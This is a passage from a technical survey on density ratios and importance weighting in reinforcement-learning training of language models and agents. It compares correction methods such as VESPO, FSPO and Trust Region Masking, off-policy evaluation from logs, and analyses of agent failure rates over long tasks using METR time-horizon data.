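The method drops whole responses because ignoring only the offending token would still leave it in the prefix of every later token. *FlashREINFORCE* uses the same argument for accepting or rejecting complete trajectories.

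Clipping also fails to limit large ratios when the advantage A is negative. PPO's objective for a token is the smaller of w_h · A and clip(w_h) · A, where clip keeps the ratio within a range such as 0.8 to 1.28. If A is negative and a rounding difference makes w_h equal to 900, the smaller value is the unclipped one. The token then contributes to the update with a weight of 900, although the ratio reflects only numerical noise.

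The guarantee for Trust Region Masking requires the limit δ to hold at every reachable prefix, including those in rejected responses, so a single rejected response shows that the condition is false. Li and colleagues suggest that an acceptance rate above 70% gives reasonable confidence in the condition, but a high rate shows only that violations are uncommon.

Tests of the method trained Qwen3-8B-Base on mathematics problems, using vLLM for sampling and PyTorch's FSDP for training. Each batch was the same size as the mini-batch, so the mismatch came mainly from differences between the two programs rather than from outdated parameters. With PPO clipping, accuracy on AIME 2025 collapsed and the gap between the two programs' probabilities grew rapidly. Training remained stable with masking at δ = 0.05.

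With a threshold of 0.05, the tightest bound based on D_max alone is about 2,600 at 4,096 tokens, which is far too large to be informative. The experiment therefore supports the method as a practical filter but doesn't test the guarantee. It also doesn't show that the maximum is the right criterion, because a variant that limited only the average divergence per token, to 0.001, was also stable. With looser thresholds of 0.1 for the maximum and 0.002 for the average, neither criterion prevented collapse alone, but the two together did.

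Masking also favors short responses. If each token independently has one chance in 10,000 of exceeding the threshold, about 90% of 1,000-token responses remain, but only 37% of 10,000-token responses do. Li and colleagues propose a variant to reduce this bias.

### Reshaping the sequence ratio

VESPO, the method from Shen and colleagues, starts from the full sequence ratio but replaces w with

φ(w) = w^a · exp(b · (1 − w))

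They use a = 2 and b = 3 for responses with positive advantages, and a = 3 and b = 2 for negative advantages. A response with a positive advantage gets a weight of 1 if w = 1, about 1.1 if w = 0.5, 0.2 if w = 2 and practically zero if w = 20. The weight never exceeds 1.25 with either setting, so its second moment stays below 1.6 at any response length.

Controlling the variance this way introduces bias. Shen and colleagues show that replacing the sequence ratio with any function φ(w) amounts to averaging over a distribution proportional to μ(y | x) · φ(w). For VESPO, this distribution concentrates on responses to which the two policies give similar probabilities. With the spread that Mao and colleagues measured, log w is often 3 nats or more from zero at 10,000 tokens, and VESPO would give responses with such ratios very little weight.

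For GSPO, the new distribution is proportional to μ^(1 − 1/H) · π^(1/H), which approaches μ as responses get longer. At 1,000 tokens, the weight therefore corrects almost nothing and mainly determines which responses are clipped. It can also be the same for responses with very different sequence ratios. If every token has a ratio of 1.01, the weight is 1.01 for both a 100-token response, whose sequence ratio is 2.7, and a 1,000-token response, whose sequence ratio is 21,000.

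Shen and colleagues compared VESPO with GRPO, GSPO and SAPO, which replaces clipping with a smooth function of each per-token ratio. They trained on mathematics problems, with sequences limited to 16,384 tokens. To vary staleness, they split each batch into 4 to 64 mini-batches, so with 64, the last mini-batch was sampled from parameters 63 updates old. The table gives average accuracy on four sets of mathematics problems for Qwen3-30B-A3B-Base, a mixture-of-experts model.

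| Mini-batches per batch | GRPO | GSPO | SAPO | VESPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 54.0% | 59.9% | 65.2% | 70.0% |
| 8 | 57.0% | 59.1% | 51.7% | 70.0% |
| 16 | 51.1% | 58.3% | 50.5% | 67.3% |
| 32 | 52.4% | 50.0% | 20.9% | 64.5% |
| 64 | 48.6% | 47.6% | 16.5% | 61.8% |

VESPO loses accuracy as the data get older, but it stays ahead throughout. Its lead over GSPO is 10 points with 4 mini-batches and 14 points with 64, so staleness explains only part of the advantage. A mismatch between the sampling and training programs may explain some of the rest. In a separate test of that mismatch, VESPO did as well as GRPO with routing replay, which makes the training program use the same subnetworks that the sampling program used.

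The benefit was much smaller for models that are not mixtures of experts. With 8 mini-batches, VESPO tied with SAPO at 60.9% on Qwen3-8B-Base and scored 28.3% on Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, compared with 26.8% for GRPO. The comparison may favor VESPO somewhat, because the researchers chose its settings through their own experiments but used published settings for the other methods.

### Clipping responses of different lengths

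Mao and colleagues kept the sequence ratio but changed the clipping range. Since the standard deviation of log w grows as √H, a fixed range excludes more of the long responses. With the spread they measured, a range of 1/1.667 to 1.667 for w would exclude about 60% of 1,000-token responses and 87% of 10,000-token responses. In GSPO, the standard deviation of log w divided by H shrinks as 1/√H, so a fixed range for the length-normalized ratio excludes more of the short responses instead.

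FSPO allows log w to vary by 0.03 · √H in either direction, so the upper limit on w is about 2.6 at 1,000 tokens and 20 at 10,000. If log w is roughly normal, this range excludes about a third of responses at every length. In training, all of these methods clip a smaller share of responses, because clipping affects only one side of the range for each sign of the advantage.

They measured the imbalance as half the average relative deviation of the acceptance rate from its mean across lengths. This was 0.037 for FSPO, 0.162 for RLOO, which applies a fixed range to the sequence ratio, and 0.264 for GSPO. They also prove that a smaller value gives a better guarantee on how closely the clipped update matches the direction of the true one, provided that clipping does little damage among responses of the same length.

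The FSPO experiments used two models, trained on mathematics problems with a limit of 18,000 tokens and four mini-batches per batch. On Qwen3-8B-Base, the best saved version from FSPO averaged 49.8% on three test sets, compared with 47.8% for RLOO, 47.7% for GRPO and 47.0% for GSPO. On Qwen3-1.7B-Base, RLOO's best version scored 29.4% and FSPO's scored 29.2%. The training configuration lists only one random seed, so differences of this size are weak evidence that one method is better than another.

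Another experiment helps to separate the effect of balancing clipping across lengths from the effect of a looser limit for long responses. Raising RLOO's fixed upper limit to 20, about what FSPO allows at 10,000 tokens, did not improve RLOO's results. RLOO's responses also grew very long and full of filler during training. Mao and colleagues suggest that clipping removed many long wrong answers from the updates, so the model was penalized too little for them.

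These experiments don't show which weight is best. GSPO beat GRPO on Qwen3-8B-Base in Shen and colleagues' tests, but GRPO did slightly better in Mao and colleagues' tests. FSPO gives considerable weight to a 10,000-token response with a ratio of 15, while VESPO gives it almost none, yet both papers report improvements over the same two methods.

The corrections also differ in what they estimate, even with unlimited data.

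| Correction | What the average update reflects |
|---|---|
| Sequence ratio | The target policy π, without bias |
| Per-token ratio | Separate changes to single tokens in responses that μ writes |
| Prefix ratio with a final reward | Prefixes from π, continuations from μ |
| GSPO | A mixture very close to μ for long responses |
| VESPO | Mainly responses with similar probabilities under both policies |
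| Trust Region Masking | Changes to single tokens, counting only accepted responses |
| FSPO | The sequence ratio, with similar shares of responses clipped at each length |

### Evaluating a new policy from logs

Developers who have logged responses from an old policy may also want to know how well a new one would score. They can reweight the logged scores by the sequence ratio, or generate responses with the new policy and score those directly.

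Landesberg and Narayan (2025) argue in *Causal Judge Evaluation* that reweighting is limited on long text even if every ratio is exact, because the share of logged responses that are typical of the new policy falls exponentially with length.

They tested both approaches with five policies on 4,961 prompts from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare chatbots. GPT-5 supplied the trusted scores. For direct scoring, a cheaper model judged new responses, and they calibrated it with a small sample of the trusted scores. Direct scoring ranked pairs of policies correctly 94% of the time, compared with 38% for ordinary self-normalized reweighting, which is worse than the 50% expected from guessing.

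Smoothing the weights raised the effective sample size from below 1% to above 80% of the data, but ranking accuracy was still only 47%. A large effective sample size therefore doesn't prove that reweighting works, because smoothing can make the weights more even without adding the responses missing from the logs.

Landesberg and Narayan explain the failure with a lower bound on the standard error of reweighting:

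(σ / √n) · (α / √b) · √(1 + χ²)

Here α is the share of the new policy's responses that fall in a region typical of it, and b is the share of logged responses in that region. Within the region, σ is the smallest spread of scores, and χ² measures how differently the two policies distribute their responses. The researchers set α to 90% and found b between 19% and 49%. This poor coverage, which they emphasize, raises the bound by a factor of only 1.3 to 2.1 by itself. They report total factors of 24 to 61, so most of the increase presumably comes from the χ² term, which can grow exponentially with response length.

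Numerical mismatch also distorted the ratios here. One of the five policies was a copy of the logging policy, so all its ratios should have been 1, but its effective sample size before smoothing was only 26% of the data, which corresponds to a second moment of about 3.8. If log w is roughly normal, errors of about 1.2 nats in the log probability of a whole response would be enough to produce a second moment that large.

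Landesberg and Narayan consider reweighting viable for short outputs, nearly identical policies and choices among a few tools. For open-ended text they recommend direct scoring, because generating new responses usually takes fewer resources than obtaining trusted scores. Direct scoring uses no density ratio, but it requires the judge's calibration to hold for the new policy. Calibrated scores for a policy designed to be unhelpful were 0.31 too high on average, an error they detected by checking a small sample of its responses against trusted scores.

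## Long reasoning traces and agent trajectories

An agent is a language model that uses tools. It writes a command or query, reads the result and continues until it finishes the task. This can take dozens of turns and tens of thousands of tokens, so the sequence ratio can become very large. However, the transcript also contains text the model did not write, and the agent changes things outside the transcript, such as files on a computer. Both facts affect the size of the ratio and what developers can do about it.

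### Actions and observations

Dang, Just and Jia (2026), in *Selecting Long-Horizon Trajectories for Reliable and Efficient Terminal-Agent Training*, study agents that type commands into a computer terminal. At turn t, the agent reads an observation o_t, such as the output of its last command, and writes an action a_t. Its choice depends on the history h_t, which contains all earlier actions and all observations up to o_t. The probability of a whole trajectory is the product of the policy's probabilities for the actions and the environment's probabilities for the observations. The sequence ratio over T turns is therefore

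w = [product over t of π(a_t | h_t) / π_ref(a_t | h_t)] · [product over t of P_new(o_t | h_{t−1}, a_{t−1}) / P_old(o_t | h_{t−1}, a_{t−1})]

Here P_old describes the environment that produced the logged trajectories, and P_new describes the one where the target policy will act. If the environment hasn't changed, every factor in the second product is 1. Each factor in the first product is a product of per-token ratios, so the length H includes only the tokens the model writes, including any reasoning before a command. When the agent reads a 5,000-token log file, the file adds no per-token ratios, but it can change the ratios of later tokens because it becomes part of their prefix.

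Suppose an agent takes 50 turns and writes 400 tokens in each, with an average KL divergence of 0.001 nats per token. The total over these 20,000 tokens is 20 nats, however many tokens the tools return. The exp(KL) rule then gives exp(20), or about 4.9 × 10⁸, as the number of trajectories needed to estimate the target's average score from the reference model's logs, provided that log w stays close to its average.

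If the environment has changed, the second product no longer cancels. Suppose a tool timed out on 1% of calls when developers logged the trajectories and now times out on 10%. Over 50 calls, this adds 7.2 nats to the KL divergence, which multiplies the number of trajectories needed by about 1,400. A database with entirely new contents is worse, because the logs include none of the observations the agent would now receive.

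Developers can usually calculate the first product by running both models on the logged text. They rarely know how likely a website or human user was to give a particular reply, so they usually can't correct for a changed environment by reweighting.

### Different wordings, same state

In plain text, only one sequence of tokens leads to a given prefix, so the step coverage coefficient is as large as the sequence coverage coefficient. For agents, the step coverage coefficient can be smaller, because many wordings of a tool call have the same effect.

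Suppose an agent runs one command at each of 50 turns and can write each command in two equivalent ways. The reference policy uses each wording half the time, while the target policy uses the first wording 90% of the time. The sequence coverage coefficient is 1.8⁵⁰, or about 6 × 10¹², and the KL divergence is 18.4 nats, although both policies do the same work. If the state records only the turn number and the condition of the files, both policies reach every state equally often. The step coverage coefficient is then 1.8, or 1 if the two wordings count as the same action.

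Agent tasks often meet one of the conditions for merging states, because a final test scores the files, not the wording of the agent's commands. The other condition is harder to meet. The theorem of Jia and colleagues requires the reference model's next action to depend only on the merged state, but an agent's earlier commands normally stay in its prefix. The model may continue in the same style of command or keep relying on a wrong explanation it wrote earlier. The states then merge only approximately, a case the theorem doesn't cover.

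The condition would hold exactly if the model's input at each turn contained only the current files and a fixed instruction. But the input would then omit the repairs already tried, unless the files recorded them. Some systems replace old turns with a model-written summary. Two histories merge if they have the same summary and the same files, but summaries of different histories rarely match word for word. The summary tokens also count toward the ratio.

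Merging also doesn't help when the policies differ in what they do. Suppose a task takes 50 turns, only one command is right at each turn, and any wrong command makes the task fail. If the target picks the right command with probability 0.9 and the reference with probability 0.5, the target is 1.8⁵⁰ times as likely as the reference to complete the task, however the developers define the state.

### Restarting in the middle of a task

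The earlier section on partial responses showed how much a model can save by restarting from a good prefix. Restarting a plain-text response requires only the prefix, but restarting an agent also requires restoring its environment to that point from a snapshot, a saved copy of the files and running programs.

The 20-step task from that section shows how much a snapshot helps. The model gets each step right half the time, and a checker detects each mistake immediately. We assume each step takes 30 seconds in the environment.

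| After a mistake, the developer can | Steps in the environment | Total time |
|---|---|---|
| Restore a snapshot from just before it | 40 | 20 minutes |
| Reset the environment and replay the commands that worked | 230 | 1.9 hours |
| Only start a new attempt from the beginning | 2.1 million | 2 years |

In the second row, the agent makes one mistake per step on average, and each requires replaying all the earlier steps. This adds 190 replayed commands to the 40 new ones. Replaying works only if the environment responds the same way each time.

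Neither method is available on live systems that other people are changing, or after irreversible actions such as sending an e-mail. Developers can train the agent in a simulated copy instead. But if the copy behaves differently from the real system, the observation probabilities no longer cancel in the density ratio when developers use data from the copy to predict real performance.

Even complete attempts can be slow to collect. According to *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, an evaluation consists of about 1,000 runs and should take about a day in theory. In practice, it takes at least one to two weeks, because the infrastructure breaks, some tasks need repairs and people have to review suspicious runs.

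### Updating turns in reverse order

Many training methods give every turn in a trajectory the same credit, which is the final reward minus the average reward for that prompt. Suppose an agent's chance of success is 0.5, but a good first turn raises it to 0.9. If the agent then succeeds, its second turn gets a credit of 0.5, although that turn could have raised the chance of success by at most 0.1.

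According to the analysis in *SeeUPO* (Hu, Fu and colleagues, 2026), the excess credit does not bias a plain policy gradient if rewards are undiscounted, meaning that later rewards count as much as earlier ones. It does bias methods such as GRPO, which combine this kind of credit with PPO's clipping. PPO itself avoids the problem by training a second network, called a critic, to estimate the value of each prefix, but its convergence guarantee assumes that those estimates are perfect.

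SeeUPO needs no critic. It treats each turn as a separate decision-maker and updates the turns from last to first, so the update to an earlier turn can account for how the later turns have improved. Hu and colleagues prove that SeeUPO converges to the best policy in an idealized model of multi-turn tasks. Foster and colleagues' algorithm uses the same idea, learning token positions from last to first.

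SeeUPO was tested on AppWorld and BFCL v4, two sets of tasks that require several rounds of tool use. Averaged over both, Qwen3-14B succeeded on 60.8% of attempts after training with SeeUPO, a relative improvement of 43% to 55% over the other methods. Qwen2.5-14B succeeded on 53.1%, a relative improvement of 24% to 42%. Updating the turns in reverse order worked better than the other orders tested.

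These are large gains, but they don't show that the method avoids the growth of the sequence ratio. In the 50-turn example, each turn has a divergence of 0.4 nats and the whole trajectory has 20, so weighting a single turn is far easier than weighting the trajectory. But the logged rewards are out of date once the later turns have changed, and correcting them takes either new trajectories or importance weights for all the later turns. The claimed gap in theory is also narrower than it first appears. Hu and colleagues regard undiscounted rewards as hard to arrange in multi-turn tasks, but a single reward at the end, counted in full, seems to satisfy that condition.

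Dang and colleagues divided trajectories differently, training Qwen3-8B to imitate only about the first 4,000, 8,000, 12,000 or 16,000 tokens of each terminal session by a stronger model. They then gave each trained model eight attempts at every Terminal-Bench task. Successful attempts rose from 78 at 4,000 tokens to 97 at 8,000 and 111 at 12,000. Training on 16,000 tokens took 43% longer than on 12,000 but led to only 110 successes.

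A two-stage method did better, raising the number of successes at 16,000 tokens from 110 to 126. It first trained on the beginnings of all sessions, then only on the continuations that had the highest probability under the partly trained model. With half of the long continuations, the number of successes was still 122. A likelier continuation has a smaller sequence ratio, so this selection favors targets with small ratios. The results fit the idea that such targets are easier to learn, although the selected sessions may also differ in other ways.

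### Long correct responses before and after training

Reasoning models can write tens of thousands of tokens before they answer, even without using tools. In *S3AC*, Shen, Cheng and colleagues (2026) trained Intern-S2-Preview-35B with verifiable rewards on mathematics, science, reasoning and instruction following. Among the model's responses longer than 24,000 tokens, 5.0% were correct before training and 61.8% were correct at step 1,600.

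The number of long responses per correct one fell from 20 to 1.6 over training, but the two percentages describe different groups of responses. Before training, responses averaged about 11,300 tokens, so those over 24,000 were more than twice the average length, and many probably came from very hard problems or from reasoning that kept repeating itself. Late in training, the average was around 24,000 tokens, so the long group included many ordinary responses.

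This selection could produce the same numbers even if the model did not improve. Suppose the model solves easy problems 80% of the time and hard ones 5% of the time, both before and after training. If only hard problems lead to long responses at first, 5% of the long responses are correct. If the model then starts writing more on every problem, until three quarters of the long responses come from easy ones, 61% of the long responses are correct.

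Selection is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because the model's scores on separate benchmarks also improved during training. But Shen, Cheng and colleagues don't report whether the two samples used the same prompts, so the size of the real effect is unclear. Measuring success rates on a fixed set of prompts, including responses of every length, would separate improvement from selection.

Their experiments also show that longer responses don't necessarily mean better reasoning. After training with a different method, REINFORCE++, collapsed, responses averaged 29,500 tokens but earned an average reward of −0.87. Correct answers earned 1 and wrong ones −1, so only about 6.5% of the responses were correct.

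A critic trained only on the initial model's responses has few long correct examples to learn from, although the improved model will produce many. Shen, Cheng and colleagues therefore trained one critic on responses from models of different strengths and another only on responses from the initial model. After 1,600 steps, the policy trained with the first critic averaged 80.8% on seven benchmarks, and the policy trained with the second averaged 79.9%. This is only weak evidence that better coverage caused the difference, because the first critic also had almost ten times as many training tokens and the researchers did not systematically test how much results vary between random seeds. They also did not test agents that use tools.

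### Do agents fail at a constant rate?

Several earlier examples assumed that a model gets each step right with the same probability, independently of the others. The success rate p on the whole task then falls exponentially with the number of steps, so the success-conditioned policy's ratio, 1/p, grows exponentially. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed that agents behave roughly like this.

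Ord's evidence came from METR's time horizons. METR times people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, and estimates how an agent's success rate p falls as tasks get longer. The 50% horizon is the task length at which the agent should succeed half the time. Ord suggested that an agent has a constant chance of failing for each minute the task would take a person. The 50% horizon is then a half-life, and 1/p doubles with every additional half-life. This predicts that the 80% horizon is about 0.32 times the 50% horizon (log 0.8 / log 0.5).

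| Agent | 50% horizon | 80% horizon | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant failure rate | any | – | 0.32 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 59 min | 15 min | 0.25 |
| Claude Opus 4.5, on METR's original tasks | 4 h 49 min | 27 min | 0.09 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 11 h 59 min | just over 1 h | about 0.09 |
| Claude Opus 4.6, with no failures on tasks under 15 min | about 9 h | over 2 h | over 0.22 |

Ord considered the result for Claude 3.7 Sonnet consistent with his prediction, given the noise in the data. Later models are much further from the prediction. In February 2026, Ord withdrew the hypothesis in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, after a new analysis fitted METR's data with Weibull curves. The shape parameter of a Weibull curve is 1 if the failure rate is constant and below 1 if the rate falls as the task goes on. The fitted shape was about 0.6 for agents and 0.37 for people.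 A shape of 0.6 implies a ratio of 0.15 between the two horizons, which is still above the figure for Opus 4.5, and Ord wrote that he was puzzled by that model's results.

Part of the gap may come from how METR fits its curves. METR (2026) explains that a few failures on very easy tasks flatten the curve, which lowers the 80% horizon and raises the 50% horizon. When METR replaced all of Opus 4.6's failures on tasks under 15 minutes with successes, the ratio more than doubled (last row of the table), even though the results on longer tasks were unchanged. Errors in the estimated human times also tend to lower the 80% horizon. A ratio of 0.09 is therefore not strong evidence about what happens during a long task.

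The horizons also can't be converted into response lengths, because they measure a task's difficulty by how long it takes people, not by how long the agent works or how many tokens it writes. METR finds that agents usually finish several times faster than people, partly because they take fewer actions. A constant failure rate per human minute would therefore not imply a constant rate per token. METR also excludes work that splits into independent parts, such as 1,000 separate one-hour mathematics problems, even though independent failures are most plausible there.

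### Tasks of equal length are not equally hard

Ord's first paper already mentioned another explanation in a footnote. If every task has a constant failure rate but some tasks have higher rates than others, the average success rate falls more slowly than an exponential. The hard tasks fail early, so the average over longer tasks depends increasingly on the easy ones.

For example, suppose that an agent has a half-life of 18 hours on 60% of tasks and 30 minutes on the other 40%. Its 80% horizon is then about 28 minutes and its 50% horizon about 4 hours 46 minutes, almost the same as for Opus 4.5. Its average success rate on 8-hour tasks is 44%, but the expected number of attempts per success, 1/p, is 1.4 for the easier kind of task and about 65,000 for the harder kind. The average success rate is therefore a poor predictor of how many attempts a particular task needs.

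There is good evidence that task difficulty varies a lot. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest. If each task had a 50% chance of success, six runs would all have the same result only about 3% of the time. The SeeUPO experiments show a similar pattern. The trained Qwen3-14B succeeded on 60.8% of attempts. If all tasks were equally hard, at least one of four attempts would succeed on about 98% of tasks, but the actual figure was 72.9%.

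*Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) proves that the horizon curve alone cannot show whether tasks vary in difficulty or the failure rate falls during each task. Every log-logistic curve, the type METR fits, can be written as a mixture of constant failure rates if its 80% horizon is at most a quarter of its 50% horizon. All the measured ratios in the table are that low. The same curves are also compatible with failure rates that rise during each task.

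Running the same task twice can help show whether the failure rate changes during the task. If the rate is constant and one run succeeds with probability p, both runs succeed with probability p², which is also the chance that one run succeeds on a task of the same kind that is twice as long. The length at which both runs succeed half the time is therefore half the ordinary 50% horizon, even if difficulty varies between tasks. A gap between these two lengths smaller than a factor of 2 suggests that the failure rate rises during a task, and a larger gap suggests that it falls.

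Zhao applied this test to two releases of METR's data. No model had a 95% confidence interval entirely above 2. In the older release, the intervals for all five of the strongest models were entirely below 2, even when Zhao compared only runs from different batches, which are less likely to share technical problems. In the newer release, this held for three of the five strong models with enough data, but for none of ten when Zhao used only tasks with measured human times.

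These results cast doubt on the idea that the failure rate falls during a task, but they don't establish that it rises. The test assumes that repeated runs are independent and that the mix of difficulties is the same at every task length. It also treats a short task as the first part of a longer one. Zhao points out that the factor would also be below 2 if difficulty for the agent grew faster than human time. In the extreme case where an agent either always or never solves each task, the factor is 1 regardless of how failures build up within a task.

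METR has since changed its task set. In the version behind these figures, only 31 of 228 tasks took people 8 hours or longer, according to METR (2026), and measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) published an update in November 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that the update adds much longer and more open-ended tasks, and that models remain weaker at judgment than at coding. When models had to design new evaluations, METR's staff considered none of the evaluations useful. The time a task takes people is likely to predict an agent's success rate even less reliably when a task set mixes such different kinds of work.

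### Recovering from mistakes

The constant-rate model also assumes that one failed step ruins the whole task, but agents can often notice a mistake in the next observation and repair it. Dang and colleagues examined the 111 successful attempts of their model trained on 12,000 tokens per session. In 82, the failure they were looking for occurred, and the agent then diagnosed and fixed it.

Recovering from mistakes can greatly reduce the ratio. In the earlier example of 1,000 steps with a 1% chance of failure at each, 1/p was about 23,000. If the model repairs 90% of its mistakes, the failure rate falls to 0.1% per step and 1/p falls to about 2.7. 1/p still grows exponentially with task length if a fixed share of mistakes goes unrepaired, but tasks can be about ten times as long for the same 1/p. Repairs take extra turns, and an agent can't undo an irreversible action.

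Zhao concludes that finding out how the failure rate changes would require running the same task several times at each of several lengths. This avoids the main problem with METR's data, because the added steps can be the same kind as the earlier ones. Zhao cites controlled experiments by Sinha, Hou, Serval and their co-authors that vary the length of one task or score errors at each step.

The table shows why the answer matters for the success-conditioned policy. In all three cases, the model has a 37% chance of completing 1,000 steps.

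| Failure rate during the task | 1/p at 1,000 steps | 1/p at 2,000 steps | 1/p at 4,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Falls with the square root of the steps taken | 2.7 | 4.1 | 7.4 |
| Stays constant | 2.7 | 7.4 | 55 |
| Rises in proportion to the steps taken | 2.7 | 55 | 8.9 million |

Results at 2,000 steps would distinguish these cases, but success at a single length can't. Zhao also suggests inserting errors deliberately. If the failure rate rises only after an error, the model's own earlier mistakes probably make later ones more likely, and removing them from the prefix might help. If it rises just as fast in an error-free history, the length of the prefix is more likely to be the problem.
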